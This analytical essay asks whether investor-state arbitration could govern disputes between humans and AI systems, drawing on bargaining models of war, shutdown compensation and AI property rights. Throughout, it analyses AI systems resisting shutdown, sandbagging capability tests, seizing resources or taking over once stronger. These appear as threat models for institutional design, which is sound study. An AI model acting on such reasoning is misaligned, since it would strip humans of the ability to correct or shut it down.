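Requiring compensation for a shutdown can discourage one that ought to happen. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model will cause $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so the developer should switch the model off if it brings in less than that. But if a shutdown triggers $1 million in compensation, it is cheaper to leave the model running. A $1 million debt for a finished drug design has no such effect, because the developer owes it whether or not the model keeps running. The treaty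 should therefore protect payment for work already done and allow little or no compensation for the future that the system lost.

Every developer could instead pay in advance into a common fund that compensates systems for their lost future. Switching off a model would then cost its developer nothing extra, but the fund would also do nothing to discourage careless shutdowns. The payments could not be generous, because a system that stood to receive more from being switched off than from continuing to run would have a reason to alarm its engineers into shutting it down.

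### Is that enough for the AI system?

An AI system might think this a bad deal. It could collect its fee for the drug design, and the developer could switch it off the next day for no good reason. If the system's goal depends on its continuing to run, the tribunal would have no power over what the system cares about most. In Salib and Goldstein's account, the expectation of being switched off also gives AI systems a reason to fight. A tribunal that can never rule on shutdown seems to leave that reason in place.

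An AI system that gave up such a right would be giving up a promise it had little reason to believe. Salib and Goldstein, as noted earlier, doubt that humans would keep honouring the right once it became burdensome, and a government that believed a model was dangerous would probably also ignore a ruling in the model's favour.

The tribunal could still have a limited role. Once a dangerous model is off and its weights are sealed, deleting them adds only a little safety, mostly against theft. The contract could let the developer switch the system off at once but require a hearing before it destroys the last copy. If the developer destroyed that copy without a hearing, it would owe the foundation a fixed sum. This would not discourage an emergency shutdown, because the developer would owe nothing if it kept a copy. The system would have no assurance that anyone would ever turn it on again, but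 the developer would have a financial reason to keep that possible.

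## What happens when the AI side becomes the stronger party?

Giving the developer the final decision on shutdown works only while the developer can shut the system down. Investor-state arbitration similarly assumes that the state will remain the stronger party. It restrains a government on behalf of a company that could never fight it, and nobody expects a mining company with an award against Peru to become more powerful than the country. But an AI system that designs drugs this year could have successors that run factories, power grids and data centres, and those successors might win if it came to a fight.

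### Only one side gets to sue

In most investment treaties only the governments make promises, so only investors have anything to sue over. The drafters saw little need to give governments a right to sue, because a government that thinks a mine is polluting a river can fine the company, send in inspectors or take it to the local courts.

A treaty that applied the rules of investor-state arbitration to AI systems would let an AI system's foundation bring a claim, but it would not let a town sue an AI system whose design had poisoned the town's water. That is tolerable while humans are stronger, because the town can use its own courts and the police can seize the machines. If AI systems became stronger, they could take claims to the tribunal or enforce them on their own, while the town would have no tribunal and no way to enforce its claims.

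Governments can sometimes answer a claim with one of their own. Burlington Resources, an American oil company, brought an ICSID case against Ecuador in 2008 over a levy on windfall oil revenue. In 2009, while the case was pending, Ecuador took over the oilfields that Burlington shared with another company, Perenco. Ecuador later counterclaimed that the companies had polluted the land around the wells. In 2017 the tribunal awarded Burlington about $380 million and Ecuador about $42 million, and the two sides later settled for $337 million, close to the difference. In Perenco's separate case, the tribunal awarded the company about $449 million and Ecuador about $54 million in 2019.

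Counterclaims like these would help the town less than they helped Ecuador. The town could file one only if the AI system filed a claim first, and a system that could take the computing time it thought it was owed would never do so. The claimant must also have agreed to let the tribunal hear the counterclaim. Burlington did agree, but in *Roussalis v. Romania* (2011) most of the tribunal refused to hear Romania's counterclaim because the treaty covered only disputes about the government's obligations. Ecuador could also subtract the damages it was awarded from what it owed the companies, but a town that owed the AI system nothing could not do this.

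Letting either side file first would fix most of this. Article 36 of the ICSID Convention already allows a government to request arbitration, and an arbitration clause in an ordinary contract usually lets either party start a case. The treaty or contract would also have to impose duties on AI parties, since Ecuador had to rely on its domestic law to show that the companies owed it anything.

The town would still have to collect, and the deposits described earlier work less well as the AI side grows richer. Losing a $10 million deposit would hurt an AI party worth $20 million, but one worth $20 billion could treat it as a minor expense. If AI systems came to control most of the hardware, humans would be in the mining company's position, owning power stations and shares in data centres that they could not move, on networks somebody else ran.

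### A fair split that stops being stable

Salib and Goldstein adapt an example from the study of war to show why two hostile sides might still prefer peace. In their example, humans and AI systems compete for all the available resources. A war would destroy 20% of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%. Fighting would therefore get each side 40% on average, so any agreement that gives the AI side between 40% and 60% is better than war for both. A tribunal could easily enforce an even split, because neither side would gain by breaking it.

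If the AI side's chance of winning rises to 90%, fighting is worth 72% to the AI side and only 8% to humans. The AI side's share now has to be between 72% and 92% for neither side to do better by fighting. Under an award that enforces the old even split, the AI side would get 50% when it could expect 72% by force.

More generally, if the AI side wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction c of the resources, the AI side's share must be at least p(1 − c) and at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). With c at 20%, this gives:

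| AI side's chance of winning | Smallest share it prefers to war | Largest share humans prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 62.5% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 72% | 92% |

The range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting is always 20 points wide, because that is how much peace saves, so some peaceful agreement is always possible. But the range shifts as the AI side grows stronger, and an agreement that was inside it one year can fall outside it the next. An even split lasts only until the AI side's chance of winning passes 62.5%. If that chance started at 50% and rose by five points a year, the split would last two and a half years.

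The tribunal could have the power to revise the split every year so that it stayed within the range. In the model this would keep the peace, but the awards would only reflect each side's strength. By the last row of the table, the tribunal would have cut the humans' share from 50% to somewhere between 8% and 28%.

A small share could still be a good outcome if AI systems made everyone much richer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of the world's resources and s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1. Afterwards, a share of 1/s leaves them equally well off. An 8% share therefore leaves humans no worse off than before only if AI has made resources at least 12.5 times as productive.

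Bargaining doesn't guarantee that humans will be as well off as they were before they had to deal with AI systems. The weaker side is assured only of what it would get if the talks failed, and a strong opponent can make that outcome much worse than humans' earlier situation. In Mohseni's account, an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

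### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would do better to avoid the losses of war by agreeing on a split that reflected their strength. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay about rival states, his two main answers were that states hide how strong and determined they are, and that they cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement. Powell (2006) argued that a large, rapid shift in power is the common cause of several kinds of war. A side that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep today's terms, so the declining side may fight while it still has a chance.

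The bargaining example shows how an expected shift in power can lead to war. Suppose the world's resources yield $100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them and give the winner the rest. Humans value each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, and everyone knows the AI side's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% next year. If humans attack now, they get an average of $40 a year, which is worth $400 today. If they wait, the AI side can offer them at most all $100 this year. From next year, it would rather fight than accept less than $72 a year, so humans can count on at most $28 a year, worth $252 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most $352, so humans attack despite the destruction.

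Compared with a war now, both sides would prefer a deal in which humans received everything this year and $34 a year after that. Humans would value the deal at $406. The AI side would get $66 a year from next year, which is worth $594 today if it weighs the future as humans do, while a war now would be worth $400 to it. But next year the AI side could expect $72 a year by fighting, so it would break the deal. The deal would hold only if breaking it cost the AI side more than $6 a year.

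The extra $6 is a small sum, but a tribunal could not be relied on to impose it, because the tribunal would probably not survive the attack that broke the deal. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about a pact against fighting. The $6 would have to come from something else the AI side lost by attacking, such as future trade.

A slower shift causes less trouble. If the AI side's chance rose to only 60% next year, humans could keep up to $52 a year without provoking it, and waiting would be worth up to $568 to them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein therefore proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities. He expects sudden jumps in ability to be a particular danger with AI, since steady increases in data and computing power can produce them. Such jumps seem unusual among states, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic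 shifts as exceedingly rare.

The two sides also have to agree on their odds of winning a war, and Goldstein doubts that they will, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. If humans think they have a 50% chance of winning, they want at least 40% of the resources. If the AI side thinks it has an 80% chance, it wants at least 64%. The two demands add up to 104%, so no split satisfies both. A tribunal that could order tests of an AI party's abilities might narrow the disagreement, though an AI party that planned to fight would have good reason to do badly on them.

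### Is trade worth more than victory?

Salib and Goldstein rely on trade to make peace attractive. In the larger game around their goods game, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. A side that attacks while the other is trading gets 5,000, and the game ends. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, so a side that expects at least that many trades does better by trading than by attacking. They say in a footnote that they ignore discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones), and that including it would generally just require more rounds.

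This holds only if a side discounts future rounds very little. Let δ be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with the present one. An endless series of trades is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). The total is 3,000 if δ is 0.999, and it exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

The patience this requires depends on the length of a round. If the parties trade once a day, a daily weight of 0.9994 compounds to about 0.80 a year, and many people and companies are more patient than that. If they trade once a year, each side would have to discount the future by less than 0.06% annually, which hardly anyone does.

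The weight also has to reflect the chance that trading will stop. An AI system that makes one trade a day, with a 1 in 365 chance each day that its developer will replace it, can expect only about 1,095 from all its future trades, even if it is perfectly patient. That is far less than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking. Ten trades a day would bring the total to 10,950. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore works for a system that trades heavily or expects to last a long time, but is weak for one that expects its developer to retire it soon.

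Future trade worth more than 5,000 isn't quite enough, because each side also needs to believe that the other won't attack. In the model, a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If future trade is worth V, trading is the better choice only when the probability that the other side will trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). A side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other will trade when V is 5,001, 50% sure when it is 6,000, and only 10% sure when it is 14,000.

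Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible even when trade is worth more. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the confrontation similarly, with one peaceful and one violent outcome, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems contract rights early, while humans can still easily refuse, because a concession that requires giving something up is more convincing than a statement of good intentions. A tribunal could add to that evidence. If developers had a 20-year record of losing cases to AI parties and paying promptly, an AI party would have better grounds for expecting humans to keep trading.

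Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace between humans. In a randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But they also cite a review in which about a third of the studies on trade and peace pointed the other way. Monteiro and Debs note that trade may support peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. An AI system that depended on human-run chip factories might have that fear and want to take over the factories while it could.

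The AI side's incentives also change as it gets stronger. If it could expect 50,000 from an attack while each trade was still worth 3, δ would have to exceed 0.99994.

### How powerful is too powerful?

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI system would have to be extraordinarily powerful before the incentives for peace disappeared. It would need to be almost certain of winning a war with few losses, and so quickly that humans had no time to wreck what it wanted. It would also need to have no use for human work, because otherwise it would still benefit from trade.

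Comparative advantage makes the second condition harder to meet than it sounds. In one example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI system whose most valuable resource was computing power might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if robots using some of that computing power could do the job better.

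The outcome depends on which resource the AI system lacks. Humans can live without advanced chips, so a system short of chips could gain by giving humans energy or medicines in exchange. But humans need energy to survive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They think more powerful systems would tend to escape this shortage, for example by developing fusion power. That is a reasonable guess, but humans would still have to survive until fusion power was available.

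Mohseni's model gives a threshold for how much the AI side must need humans for a deal to leave both sides better off than they would be alone. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI side could produce without human help. If the AI side doesn't care about human welfare and humans can't damage it, such a deal exists only when θ is less than 1 − m. Here m is the larger of the share humans need to be as well off as before AI and the share that keeps their workers and institutions going. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, the first share is 10%, and if the second is smaller, θ has to be below 90%. The condition doesn't depend on the AI side's capability, so a very capable system that still needed human chipmakers would have a reason to pay them.

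Once θ reaches 1, the AI side needs nothing from humans. A deal then leaves humans better off only if the damage they could do if talks failed is worth more than 10% of what the AI side could produce, the same percentage as their share. Damage worth 100 units is enough if the AI side can produce 500 units, since it is 20% of that output, but not if the AI side can produce 5,000, when it is only 2%.

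Salib and Goldstein want humans to keep that threat credible. They suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems much more than people. In the bargaining example, an AI side with a 90% chance of winning would prefer an even split to war only if war destroyed at least 44% of the resources it wanted. If it were certain to win, it would still accept an even split if war destroyed half.

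A device that lets humans destroy an AI system's chips would be dangerous, because it could go off by accident and the AI system might attack it first. It would also leave a tribunal little to do, because the threat of destruction would be what enforced the award. The award would fail once the AI system learned to protect its chips.

A more promising task for a tribunal is slowing the growth of AI power. Salib and Goldstein would make AI systems' contract rights conditional on duties, such as not buying weapons and not improving themselves without human oversight. They argue that the penalty for a breach should reflect how much it helped the system escape control, since the immediate harm will often be zero. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion to cap awards at the contract price. Caps make sense for unpaid invoices, but an AI system that gained a decisive advantage from a breach would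 come out ahead even after paying a $1 million penalty. Power-seeking cases would need their own rules, probably with a government regulator as the claimant and regular inspections to catch breaches before anyone is harmed.

### Would AI systems protect property for their own sake?

All of this assumes that humans can offer or threaten something. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that human property could be safe even if they could do neither. AI systems would own things and trade with one another, so they would need secure property rights. If a group of them robbed humans, every AI system would have to wonder whether it was next, and nobody would invest under that threat.

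Assadi's main comparison is Alaska, which he estimates is worth about $1 trillion without its federal land. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because economic disaster would follow if Americans stopped trusting property rights. He also points to the Bolsheviks, who seized industry and crops after 1917 and retreated within a few years as the economy collapsed.

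Assadi names three situations where his argument fails. One AI system might overtake everyone and have no other owners to reassure. A group of AI systems might coordinate so well that they don't need property rules. Or AI systems might settle on a rule that protects only AI systems. He considers the first unlikely, putting the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5% to 10%, though he calls the data behind such estimates extremely noisy.

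Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, find the third situation the most natural. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they note that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob his neighbours. AI systems could likewise honour one another's property and take ours. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new system that both sides trusted, and humans wouldn't have the skill to take part in either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world in which humans still owned nearly everything to a city whose laws put mice in charge of the human residents. They don't claim to know how such an arrangement would end, but they say it wouldn't last.

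Assadi doubts that AI systems could read one another so easily, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also points out that Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe.

The disagreement depends largely on whether robbing humans would make AI systems expect to be robbed themselves. An AI system that owns $10 billion and would gain $1 billion from a general seizure of human property should object if the seizure raised its own chance of losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. But if the other AI systems could see that only humans were being robbed, that chance might not rise at all, and the system should join in.

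Assadi's historical example is less reassuring than he suggests. He argues that the United States hurt itself by breaking its treaties with the Cherokee, because other tribes stopped taking American offers seriously. But he doesn't suggest that white farmers in Ohio began to fear for their own land, which is the kind of spillover that would protect humans. His beach vendor example supports him better, because the vendor and Amazon live under the same law, and a court that let Amazon rob the vendor would worry every other small business.

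Assadi draws a similar lesson. He expects AI systems to be more dangerous to human property if they arrive suddenly as a separate, powerful society than if they develop gradually inside organisations that include both humans and AI systems. This is partly why he would give them property rights. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, his doesn't require human labour to stay valuable.

Investor-state arbitration is a poor model here because it gives foreign investors a separate court. A special tribunal for disputes between humans and AI systems would draw the same line between the two groups that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to use. It would be safer for one tribunal, with one set of precedents, to hear both claims by humans against AI systems and claims by AI systems against each other. An AI system that ignored an award in a human's favour would then weaken a rule it relied on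 against its rivals. AI systems might still set up a faster court of their own, and they would have good commercial reasons to, since human arbitrators take months.

### When strong states lose, and when they win

Governments have been the weaker party before, and tribunals have sometimes made it easier for stronger states to divide what they took from weaker ones. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports over unpaid debts and other claims. Venezuela gave in and set aside 30% of the customs revenue at two ports for its foreign creditors. The blockading powers wanted to be paid first, while countries that had not used force, including the United States and France, wanted an equal share.

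The creditor countries that had blockaded Venezuela and those that had not took their dispute to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. In February 1904 the tribunal in the Venezuelan Preferential Case ruled unanimously for the blockading powers. The process was orderly, and the countries that lost accepted the result. But the ruling rewarded the creditors that had sent warships and gave others a reason to do the same next time. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, which is that property rules will work well among the powerful while the weaker party bears the losses.

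The reaction to the blockade of Venezuela was more encouraging. While it was under way, Luis María Drago, Argentina's foreign minister, argued that no state should use force to collect a public debt. In 1907 a Hague peace conference adopted a weaker version of his idea. Governments agreed not to use armed force to recover contract debts owed to their citizens, unless the debtor state refused arbitration, blocked it or ignored the award.

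The weaker states got the rule against collecting debts by force partly because the United States, a strong state, wanted it. The United States disliked having European navies near its coast, and an American delegate, Horace Porter, proposed the rule. Its exception, which allows force when a debtor ignores an arbitration award, would be alarming in a treaty with AI parties. If a developer ignored an award, or a government did so because it thought a model was dangerous, the AI side would have a legal excuse to use force. Any such treaty should drop the exception and let money held in escrow settle the debt.

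Strong states also ignore rulings against them. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The United States challenged the court's jurisdiction and stopped taking part when it lost that point. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed compensation. Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government, without receiving any compensation from the judgment.

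In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea, and China did not take part. An outside official appointed arbitrators to the seats China had left empty, much as ICSID's chairman can, and the tribunal went ahead. In 2016 it held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. China called the award null and void and kept its bases and patrols there.

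The Philippines' victory did give it a ruling that stronger countries also cite. Governments including the United States, Japan and Australia have called on China to respect the award, but their support has depended on their own interest in open sea lanes. A human town with an unpaid award against a much stronger AI system would need similar allies, either governments that still had some leverage or other AI systems that would lose something if the award went unpaid.
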